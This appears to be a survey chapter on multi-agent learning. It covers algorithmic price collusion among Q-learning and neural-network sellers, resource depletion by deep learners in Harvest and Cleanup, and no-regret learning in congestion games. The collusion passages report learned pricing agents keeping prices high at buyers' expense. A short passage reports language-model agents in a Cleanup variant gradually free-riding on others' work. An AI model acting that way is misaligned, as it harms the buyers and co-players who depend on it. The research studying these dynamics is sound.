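Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing departures from it. To look for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to undercut its rival for one period, then let both follow their learned policies. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices recovered within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of forced cuts were unprofitable, and they typically reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

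Two further results seemed to support punishment as the explanation. Sellers that had no memory, or that gave little weight to future profit, charged nearly competitive prices. After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot like this.

### Is the rival punishing the price cut?

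Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then tested their policies with learning and exploration switched off. The pairs averaged 0.668 on the collusion index. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices returned to their earlier pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that prices are high and that this response is real, but they dispute that the sellers have learned a rule for punishing undercutting.

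In one test, they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival still responded with a cut, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price increases set off the same price wars as cuts. This result alone is not decisive, because a seller could enforce an agreed price by responding to any departure from it. But a rule for punishing undercutting would not need to treat a price rise the same way.

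The recovery of prices is also weaker evidence of a response to cheating than it first appears. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two, so every frozen pair eventually settles into a repeating pattern. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states lead to the same pattern, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on tables filled with random values. These returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time and took about 14 periods, while the trained tables returned 99 per cent of the time and took about 5. Training made the recovery faster and more reliable, but did not make it specific to cheating.

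Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result. In 92 per cent of their sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every possible state, which they interpreted as sellers restarting cooperation after a punishment phase. Overshooting rules out a smooth drift back to the old prices, but it is compatible with both interpretations. The path back through a table of 225 states can include low prices even if the sellers have no rule about undercutting.

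Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each trained seller with a scripted rival that charged a cooperative price until the first undercut and the competitive price forever after. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut this rival within four periods. Most sellers had therefore not learned a general way of dealing with a partner that punishes. The test shows less about how they treated the partners they had trained with, because those partners behaved differently from the scripted rival. The table was large enough to hold a punishment rule, since the researchers wrote working ones by hand in the same 225 states.

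Re-matching caused the largest change. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a difference in prices alone does not explain the drop. Calvano and colleagues had re-matched sellers with learning still on, and the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had switched learning off in a similar market with 20 prices and found that re-matched sellers returned to competitive prices on average.

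Other critics had questioned whether price wars are evidence of punishment. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed that policies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme can produce the same price cut and recovery. Banchio and Mantegazza described how prices can stay high without punishment because two sellers that learn together make correlated errors in their estimates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran many of these tests on the same frozen policies and added an exact calculation of how much a seller could gain by deviating.

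### Whether undercutting would pay

Undercutting for a single period usually lowers a seller's profit. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a forced cut brought in an extra 0.035 at first but reduced discounted profit by 0.208 afterwards, and it lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. In this test, however, the seller returns to its learned policy straight after the cut and so takes part in the price war that follows. A seller could instead plan its whole sequence of prices around the rival's reactions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for each seller and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response.

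Against tit-for-tat, a policy can pass the one-period test and still earn less than it could. Suppose an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. With γ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5. If the agent defects once and then returns to its policy, both players defect forever and it gets only 6.5, so the policy passes the test. But alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.81, about 4 per cent more than steady cooperation.

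This distinction may explain an apparent conflict with Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half their pairs were in a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss from imperfect play of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute these figures, but they understand the earlier procedure to have tested one-step improvements at the prices the sellers normally reach, without searching for the best long-run plan. Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with best responses, so the explanation depends on whether Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have read the method correctly.

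Differences in training could also account for part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed 2 million steps with periodic resets, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran each session until behaviour stabilised. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule and still found an average gain of 10.4 per cent from the best plan. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely, but the result makes it unlikely that the change in training procedure caused it.

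The price war therefore deters naive price cuts but not well-planned ones, which the sellers never discover because they have stopped exploring. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a smart opponent would find little to exploit in a trained seller. If the audit is right, a competitor that could study the seller's policy would earn noticeably more by breaking the pattern, and high prices might not last once it entered the market.

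### A faster learner in the same market

Learning a pricing strategy over a million periods would take about 114 years if sellers changed prices every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces the Q-learners with soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks and keep some randomness in their policies to continue exploring. These agents choose from a continuous range of prices, and what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for nearby prices. They could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or just under six years at hourly intervals.

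The faster learners colluded less completely than the Q-learners in the main experiment. Their profit gain averaged about 30 per cent over 100 runs, compared with 85 per cent for the Q-learners. Frick then forced each trained seller to undercut for one period. In 36 per cent of these tests, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable. In most of the others, the gain from cutting was on the order of hundredths of a per cent.

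A price cut can be unprofitable even if the rival never punishes it, because undercutting gains little when prices are already close to the competitive level. Prices were still close to that level after only 10,000 periods, when 41 per cent of runs passed the test. The 36 per cent that passed at the end of training are better evidence of punishment because some sellers had raised their prices by then, and Frick found that prices in the runs that passed fell after a cut and then gradually recovered.

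Frick reaches a different conclusion about punishment from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, partly because they set different standards for it. Frick treats a price cut that loses money, followed by a price war and recovery, as evidence of a punishment scheme. The Q-learners in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit passed a similar one-period test far more often, in 92 per cent of pairs, but they also require the response to make the best possible deviation unprofitable. Frick found that 83 per cent of the unprofitable cuts stayed unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods, but did not search for the best deviation plan or re-match the sellers.

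The algorithms may also have learned different responses to price cuts. In a run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a large one. Most of the audit's Q-learners would have returned to the same prices in both cases. A response that depends on the size of the cut looks more like a punishment rule, though one run isn't enough to establish how common it is. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusions to tabular Q-learning, but most of their tests would also work on neural networks.

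Frick also reports that another policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods. Sellers using it charged high prices whatever the rival did. So even in a single market, some neural-network learners keep prices high by responding to price cuts with a price war, while others do so with no visible threat.

### Other designs and real markets

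High prices are common among Q-learning sellers, but how high they go depends on the design of the market and the algorithm. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the collusion index dropped from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.23 with 200, with the same amount of training spread over many more states. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted sellers update their estimates for every price each period, based on what each price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

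Coordination between sellers can help buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) had Q-learning sellers choose both a price and a bid for an advertisement at the top of a search results page. When buyers' search costs were high, the sellers learned to bid less, and their lower advertising costs led to prices below the competitive level. In data from Amazon, prices were likewise lower where search costs and the use of pricing algorithms were both high, but Zhao and Berman had to estimate both quantities indirectly.

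The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. According to Frick's account, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly for a station that adopted one alone. The increase took a couple of years to appear. These results support the idea that the harm comes from the combination of sellers. The study doesn't identify the kind of algorithm the stations used, since firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

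The timing is evidence against Q-learners that started untrained at the pumps, because they would have needed far more than two years of hourly prices. The stations could have used software already trained in a simulation, or a different method. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies one candidate that is much simpler than Q-learning. Its sellers estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, ignore their rivals, and charge the price that looks most profitable.

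These sellers' prices can rise together. If a rival tends to raise its price at the same time as a seller does, the seller loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. Its estimate of customers' price sensitivity is then too low, so it charges more. Baek and colleagues proved that this can push prices as high as the monopoly level, and simulations based on the Boston rental market also produced prices above the competitive benchmark. This happens without any seller punishing another, so high margins in a real market are not evidence that the sellers have learned to retaliate.

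### Measuring the harm a pair does

A competition authority that tests a suspected pricing program in isolation can miss most of the harm, because the high prices depend on both sellers. The sellers in the audit averaged about 0.67 on the collusion index with their training partners but only 0.155 against nine scripted rivals.

The demand formula gives a rough estimate of how much these prices harm buyers. If both sellers steadily charge the price corresponding to an index of 0.67, buyers lose 0.27 a period compared with competition. At 0.134, the average for re-matched sellers, they lose about 0.06. Testing sellers with unfamiliar partners would therefore miss nearly four-fifths of the loss. An auditor can avoid this by testing the sellers together, or by calculating a seller's regret from its trading record, which reflects its real partner's prices.

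Dividing the loss between the two sellers raises the same problem as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both charge 1.775, buyers lose 0.27. If either seller alone drops to the competitive price, buyers recover 0.17. The separate figures for the two sellers therefore add up to 0.34, which is more than the whole loss.

However, the other seller would change its price in response. The audit's trained sellers averaged only 0.12 on the collusion index when their rival always charged the competitive price. At those prices buyers would lose about 0.02 a period, so replacing either seller with a competitive one would remove around nine-tenths of the harm. By this measure each seller is responsible for nearly all of the harm, and an authority would need to deal with only one of them to protect buyers.

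These estimates hold only while the policies stay frozen. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched sellers and let them keep learning, prices partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. An authority that separated two sellers would have to keep measuring their prices with new partners for as long as the software keeps learning.

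## Deep independent learners in shared-resource worlds

The Q-learning sellers had only 225 situations to learn about. An agent moving around an orchard among other agents encounters more situations than a table can hold. Researchers therefore give it a neural network, which can handle situations the agent has never encountered. Each agent still learns independently from its own reward. Groups of these agents have repeatedly stripped orchards and left rivers dirty. Selfish incentives explain much of this, but some of it happens because cooperation is hard to learn.

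### Why a policy-gradient learner drifts to defection

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner cooperates with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is

3pq + 0 · p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1 · (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

The derivative of this payoff with respect to p is −1 − q, which is negative for every possible q. A policy-gradient learner therefore lowers p whatever its partner does, and the payoff gradient towards defection is steepest when the partner always cooperates.

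In practice, the agent adjusts a parameter θ that determines p, commonly through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient with respect to θ is then −(1 + q) · p(1 − p). If two agents start at p = q = 0.5 and take steps of size 1, their cooperation probabilities fall to 0.41 after one update and 0.33 after two. Their combined payoff falls from 4.5 to 4.11 and then 3.76.

The partner's payoff rises by 4 − q for each unit increase in p, but the agent's gradient does not include this term. The term ranges from 3 against a cooperator to 4 against a defector, the two externalities calculated earlier. Adding it to the agent's own derivative gives 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so an agent that followed the gradient of the group's total payoff would learn to cooperate.

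Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, draw the same lesson from earlier research: independent learning in one-round dilemmas tends towards defection because defection is usually dominant. Repetition can change this if policies depend on the past. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and b after it defects, while the agent itself ignores history. Cooperating still costs the agent 1 + q now, but it makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. Cooperation pays if

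γ(a − b)(4 − p) > 1 + q.

Against tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, and setting p and q to 1 gives the earlier threshold of γ = 2/3 for steady cooperation.

Two untrained agents rarely start near that point. Their networks respond to the past almost arbitrarily, so a − b is close to zero. With p and q at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the partner would have to be 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection before the agent gained anything by cooperating. The partner has no reason to become so responsive, because rewarding an agent that ignores the past lowers the partner's own payoff and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Each agent needs the other to reciprocate first, and meanwhile both drift towards defection. In a gridworld, reciprocity is even harder to find by chance, because noticing what another agent did and responding to it takes a long sequence of moves.

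### Gathering and Wolfpack

The first experiments with deep networks in these worlds date from 2017 and 2018. Researchers have since moved to newer algorithms but still use the games. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks in Gathering, a game where two agents collect apples worth 1 each and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival for a while. Neither agent earns or loses reward for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to get apples the rival would otherwise have collected.

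After 40 million steps of training, agents fired at each other more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues then paired aggressive policies with peaceful ones in play. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a higher discount factor can make cooperation worthwhile, but in Gathering it made these agents more aggressive. An agent that spends time aiming now has the orchard to itself later, so agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more. But when apples were so abundant that one agent could not keep up with them, even these agents left each other alone.

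In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a moving prey. When either catches it, every wolf within a set distance of the prey receives a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The wolves hunted together more when the group reward or the distance was greater. Some pairs learned to meet before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity according to DeepMind (2017), and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. They compared only two network sizes, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable learners will generally be more cooperative or more aggressive. Both games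 can produce Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

### How a group depletes an orchard

Perolat and colleagues put twelve deep Q-learning agents in a larger orchard, the game now usually called Harvest. An agent alone on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably. The group went through three phases:

- **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. Agents wandered at random and then learned to head for dense patches. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. Apples stayed plentiful.
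- **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. Agents had become so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
- **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. Agents learned to remove rivals with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were not. With rivals in time-out, the total recovered to slightly above its original level.

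*Tragedy* resulted from competence, because the agents did the most damage once they could harvest efficiently. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes their recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to restraint. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others. Inequality was also higher on maps whose layout made it easier to keep others out.

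*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* tested five plain actor-critic agents as a baseline in Harvest and Cleanup, and they failed to find a good collective outcome in either game. In this version the beam fined its target instead of removing it, so agents could not relieve pressure on the apples by removing each other. The paper identifies two obstacles to cooperation: the group's incentive problem and the need for each agent to connect its actions with consequences that arrive much later.

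Cleanup shows how severe the second obstacle can be. Each episode begins with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. Cleaning eventually makes apples grow, but in a different part of the map, where another agent may eat them first. In Harvest, overuse is rewarded immediately, so agents learn it quickly. Wei and colleagues trained independent actor-critic agents in Harvest. The agents' collective reward peaked early in training, and by the end they left hardly any apples on the map.

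### The picture with newer algorithms

Many recent experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The broadest comparison is SocialJax, which Guo and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It compares individual, common and mixed rewards for PPO agents in nine worlds. In the mixed rewards, a co-player's reward counted for a quarter, half or three-quarters as much as the agent's own. The table gives mean returns in seven of the worlds.

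| World | Selfish temptation | Individual reward | Common reward | Best of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take the other player's coin: +1 for the taker, −2 for the other | 39 | 164 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | Eat the last apples in a patch | 67 | 420 | 420 |
| Cleanup | Leave the river to others | 0 | 970 | 1,780 |
| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone instead of gold together | 446 | 726 | 741 |
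| Mushrooms | Eat the kind that benefits only the eater | 232 | 398 | 415 |
| Gift Refinement | Keep tokens that would triple if given away | 105 | 505 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "defect" tokens | 144 | 227 | 260 |

Selfish PPO agents earned about 60 per cent of the best score in Coop Mining, 16 per cent in open Harvest and nothing in Cleanup. Results in the two other worlds, which are Harvest maps divided into rooms, resembled those in open Harvest. Deep Q-networks, actor-critic agents and PPO agents have all overharvested when each pursued its own reward, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm, but its severity depends heavily on the world.

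Guo and colleagues also tested MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees information from every agent, and VDN, a value-based method that learns the team's Q-value as a sum of individual Q-values. In Cleanup, MAPPO agents cleaned 134 river tiles, compared with 110 for PPO with a common reward, 14 for VDN and 9 for PPO with individual rewards. In open Harvest, PPO agents with a common reward left an average of 24 apples on the map, compared with 21 for VDN, 18 for MAPPO and 0.9 for PPO with individual rewards.

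The third method rewards agents for keeping a set balance between their own and others' rewards. At its most altruistic setting, it scored 1,411 in Cleanup and 255 in open Harvest, where common-reward PPO scored 420. Its agents left 38 apples on the Harvest map, more than under any other method. Guo and colleagues explain that very altruistic agents may leave apples uneaten for others, so the number of apples left is a poor measure of welfare on its own.

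The PPO agents in SocialJax's main training curves share a single network, so they are not entirely separate learners even when each has its own reward. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained five PPO agents independently as a baseline. In both Harvest and Cleanup, the agents' rewards declined along nearly identical curves.

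### Bad incentives or a hard problem?

A group may fail because each agent gains by defecting, or because the agents never find out how to cooperate. The common-reward results support the first explanation. PPO agents in the same orchard earned six times as much once they shared their rewards, so PPO can learn to harvest sustainably when agents don't gain by defecting. Perolat and colleagues' result with a lone agent also supports this explanation. In a two-agent version of Harvest, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured rewards of about 0.3 per step for each agent if both cooperated and 0.06 if both defected.

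Sharing rewards improves incentives, but it also makes learning easier. In Cleanup, an agent trained on its own reward gets a reward for cleaning only if it later reaches an apple itself, whereas an agent trained on a common reward benefits whenever anyone eats. The rise from 0 to 970 therefore reflects both effects.

PPO agents reached a group score of 1,780 when a co-player's apple counted for half as much as their own. Under the common reward, they scored 810 less even though each agent was rewarded for the group's total, so selfishness cannot explain the gap. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward made it easier for agents to tell which of their actions had led to reward.

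A more direct test is to keep the rewards fixed and change the environment. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of independent PPO agents in eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2. The versions differ only in whether the agents start in fixed or random positions, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random position, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random.

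In five versions, the agents learned policies that included hunting together. In the other three, their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, which is what two foragers earn, although a joint hunt would have brought 50. The incentives can hardly explain this. If the partner hunts with probability x, hunting is better than foraging when

25x − (1 − x) > 2,

or x > 11.5 per cent. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but hunting is the better choice against a partner that picks at random, which is the usual test of risk dominance.

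The stag wandered at random in all three failed versions, which made it harder for two agents to reach it at the same time. That could push the chance of meeting a partner at the stag below 11.5 per cent during exploration. But the amount of randomness does not predict failure by itself. One failed version had only one random feature, while one of the five successful versions had a stag that was randomly placed and wandered.

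Gallego's programs offer another comparison because each controls a whole group, which removes the conflict between individual rewards. Coordinating the agents was still difficult. In Gathering, the initial, hand-designed set-up scored as little as 0.03 for efficiency, while redesigned set-ups all scored about 2.5.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they already know how. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested language-model agents that keep notes between trials in a variant of Cleanup. They cleaned the river at first, then gradually left the job to others. One agent wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others to clean and concentrate on harvesting. Incentives probably explain this decline, though the agents saw only their own apple rewards and may have underestimated how much the cleaning had contributed to them. Poor exploration cannot explain it, since the agents had already been cleaning.

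### Replaying a world with one agent replaced

An observer can rerun a simulated world with one agent's policy replaced and every other policy frozen. The change in the other agents' rewards measures the harm the original agent did compared with its replacement. Guo and colleagues used such swaps to check that their worlds were dilemmas. They trained cooperators on a common reward and defectors on individual rewards, combined them in different proportions, and averaged the rewards over 30 episodes.

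In open Harvest, a single defector severely cut the other agents' rewards by eating the last apple in patch after patch. When the orchard was split into two rooms, it took more than one defector to do serious damage, because a lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

In Cleanup, replacing one agent at a time can miss the harm. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean. When nobody cleans, replacing any one agent with a cleaner changes nothing, so every agent appears harmless even though the group gets no apples. When exactly three agents clean, replacing any one of them with a free-rider stops the apples growing, so each replacement accounts for the whole loss. To detect the harm when nobody cleans, an observer would have to replace groups of agents as well as single agents, which makes 127 possible replacement sets with seven agents.

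The choice of replacement also affects the measured harm, as the choice of default action did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* created cooperators in Harvest by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and free-riders in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. These constrained agents may behave differently from Guo and colleagues' trained ones, and so give a different figure for the same agent's harm.

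Replaying frozen policies takes much less compute than training new ones. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), seven independent PPO agents train in a Harvest world for 5 million steps, in 1,000-step episodes. Running 30 episodes with the original group and 30 more for each agent replaced in turn would take 240,000 steps. Retraining the group once for each replacement would take 35 million, about 150 times as many.

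Faster simulators have made retraining more practical. Guo and colleagues report that running a billion steps of the two-player game Coins takes under 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours using an older simulator and a standard training library on the same hardware. Retraining once for each of the two players would take under 6 hours instead of about 300.

Retraining can change the measured harm because the other agents adapt. Suppose an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defects, and we compare it with a replacement that always cooperates. Its partner has learned to cooperate unconditionally. If the partner's policy is frozen, the partner gets 0 a round with the defector instead of 3 with the replacement, so it loses 3. If the partner can retrain against the defector, it learns to defect and gets 1, so it loses 2.

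In Harvest, adaptation could make the loss larger. Guo and colleagues found that an agent there does better by defecting when some of its co-players defect. Frozen cooperators instead tend to hold back even more when a defector is present, because they learned among other cooperators. If they retrained alongside the defector, they would have an incentive to strip patches too, and one agent's overharvesting could spread through the group.

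The frozen comparison therefore measures an agent's effect on its present partners, while retraining also captures how they adapt to it. Varying the partners takes less compute if they are trained in advance. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built more than 80 test scenarios in which pretrained agents form part of the tested agent's environment. An observer could place the same agent among several such groups and see how much the measured harm varies, though none of the groups would have adapted to it.

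## No-regret learners in congestion and pricing games

Unlike the deep learners in shared orchards, no-regret learners have a performance guarantee that holds even when their co-players are also learning. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner earns on average almost as much as the best single fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others, whatever those moves were. In some games, including many road networks, this guarantee also limits how badly the whole group can do, whichever no-regret algorithm each agent uses, but in markets it does not always protect buyers.

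### The Hedge rule

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, is the standard no-regret algorithm. The agent has a fixed set of actions. After each round it works out what every action would have earned against the others' actual moves. It then chooses action *a* with probability

exp(η · U_a) / [sum of exp(η · U_b) over all actions b],

where U_a is the total that action *a* would have earned so far and η is the learning rate. The same rule can weigh rival models of the world instead of actions.

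In the Prisoner's Dilemma with η = 0.1, the agent starts with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. If its partner cooperates in the first round, cooperating would earn the agent 3 and defecting would earn it 5. The weights become exp(0.3) = 1.35 for cooperation and exp(0.5) = 1.65 for defection, and the chance of cooperating falls to 45 per cent. Defection earns at least 1 more than cooperation in every round, so after t rounds the ratio of cooperation's weight to defection's is at most exp(−0.1t). This is below 0.7 per cent after 50 rounds and below 0.005 per cent after 100.

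Hedge abandons cooperation more thoroughly than a policy-gradient learner. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the logarithm of the ratio of Hedge's cooperation weight to its defection weight falls by 0.1(1 + q) a round on average. The policy-gradient learner's parameter θ is the same logarithm, but it changes in steps proportional to (1 + q) · p(1 − p), which shrink as the learner's probability of cooperating, p, approaches zero.

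Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the guarantee. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a learning rate suited to the number of rounds n, Hedge's expected regret per round is at most

2h · √(ln k / n).

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bound is 0.83 after 100 rounds and 0.083 after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, so it also holds when the other players are learning.

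This result requires the agent to randomize. If an agent with two actions follows a deterministic rule, such as always picking the action with the best record, an adversary that knows the rule can set the reward each round to 0 for the action the agent is about to choose and 1 for the other. The agent then earns nothing, while playing one of the two actions every round would have earned at least half the maximum total.

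Hedge also needs to know what the unused actions would have earned. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can look this up in the payoff table once it sees its partner's move. An agent that sees only its own payoff can use a variant called Exp3, which divides each payoff by the probability of the action that produced it and counts zero for the other actions. These estimates are right on average but noisy, so learning takes longer.

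Regret holds the co-players' moves fixed, so it is a poor guide against a partner that reacts. An agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 a round. Because tit-for-tat cooperated every time, defection appears to have been worth 5, so the agent's regret is 2 a round. Hedge therefore shifts to defection. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and the agent earns 1 a round with no regret.

### Where groups of no-regret learners end up

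As no-regret learners play repeatedly, the proportions of time they spend on each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but their actions can cycle forever.

Swap regret is a stricter standard that compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action it used with another. The two rock-paper-scissors players who always show the same sign have no ordinary regret, but they have high swap regret because either would have won every round by playing paper for every rock, scissors for every paper and rock for every scissors. If every agent's swap regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which excludes patterns like this one.

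Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any ordinary no-regret learner into a no-swap-regret learner. Hartline describes the procedure:

1. Run one copy of the learner for each action. Each copy recommends its own probabilities.
2. Find overall probabilities that stay the same if the agent first picks a copy with those probabilities and then follows that copy's recommendation.
3. Choose an action with these probabilities.
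4. Show each copy the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of the action it belongs to.

Suppose the copy for cooperation recommends cooperating with probability 0.6 and the copy for defection recommends it with probability 0.2. The agent should cooperate with probability 1/3, because 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3. The copy for cooperation then receives a third of each payoff and the copy for defection receives two-thirds.

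Each copy is evaluated on the rounds in which the agent played that copy's action. Because the copy has low regret, switching to any other single action in those rounds would not have done much better. With k copies, the agent's swap regret is at most k times the regret of one copy.

### How much a group can lose

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources, such as roads, and each resource becomes slower or more expensive as more agents use it. Suppose a city has two roads, one that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and spend 60 minutes each. If they split evenly, they would average 45 minutes. According to the textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, traffic made up of many regret-minimising drivers, each a negligible share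 of the total, approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here is the 60-minute outcome.

In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) asked how bad outcomes can get when players minimise regret but don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium. They proved that in several broad classes of games the worst-case ratio equals the price of anarchy. Their approach also allows for some players who behave arbitrarily.

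Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a general argument for bounds of this kind. Let s be the agents' current choices and s\* the best possible arrangement. Imagine each agent in turn switching to its part of s\* while all the others stay at s, and add up what the switching agents would pay. The game is "smooth" if, for any s and s\*, this sum is at most

λ · total cost of s\* + μ · total cost of s,

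where λ and μ are fixed numbers and μ is below 1. An agent without regret pays, on average, no more than it would have paid by always using its part of s\*. Adding this up over all agents gives

average total cost ≤ λ · best total cost + μ · average total cost,

and therefore

average total cost ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] · best total cost.

The algorithm appears nowhere in this argument, only its lack of regret.

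When each road's delay rises linearly with its traffic, the ratio is 5/2. Suppose a road delays each user by one minute per user, x drivers use it now and y would use it in the best arrangement. Each of those y drivers would face a delay of at most x + 1 after switching to it alone. For whole numbers,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

The road's total delay is y² in the best arrangement and x² now, so λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 and λ/(1 − μ) = 5/2.

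A game with three drivers reaches this limit. Each driver has its own A road and B road, and a road takes each user as many minutes as it has users. A driver can take its own two roads, or a detour along both of the other drivers' A roads and one of their B roads (driver 1 uses driver 2's, driver 2 uses driver 3's, and driver 3 uses driver 1's). If all three take their own roads, each needs 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If all three take the detour, each needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15. A driver that switched back to its own roads would share its A road with two others and its B road with one, so it would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No driver has any regret, yet the group spends 5/2 times as long as necessary.

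Hedge learners would not get stuck there. If all three drivers start by choosing each route half the time, their own roads take 3.5 minutes on average and the detour takes 5.5. Each driver's own road stays faster unless both other drivers always take the detour. The bound covers the worst case across all no-regret learners, so a particular algorithm may do much better.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Hedge learners reach the worst case: both defect, and their payoffs total 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. The ratio between these totals is 3 with the usual payoffs, but lowering the punishment payoff from 1 to 0.01 raises it to 300, so no useful bound covers Prisoner's Dilemmas in general. Nor does one exist for any other class of games with an unlimited price of anarchy, because agents at a Nash equilibrium have no regret. Bounds on the players' total also leave out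 third parties, such as the buyers in a price duopoly.

### Regret-minimising sellers

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) tested Hedge and "follow the perturbed leader" in the market where Q-learning sellers had kept prices high. Follow the perturbed leader adds random bonuses to each price's past profits and picks the price with the highest total. With 15 prices and a million rounds, both algorithms settled on the competitive price.

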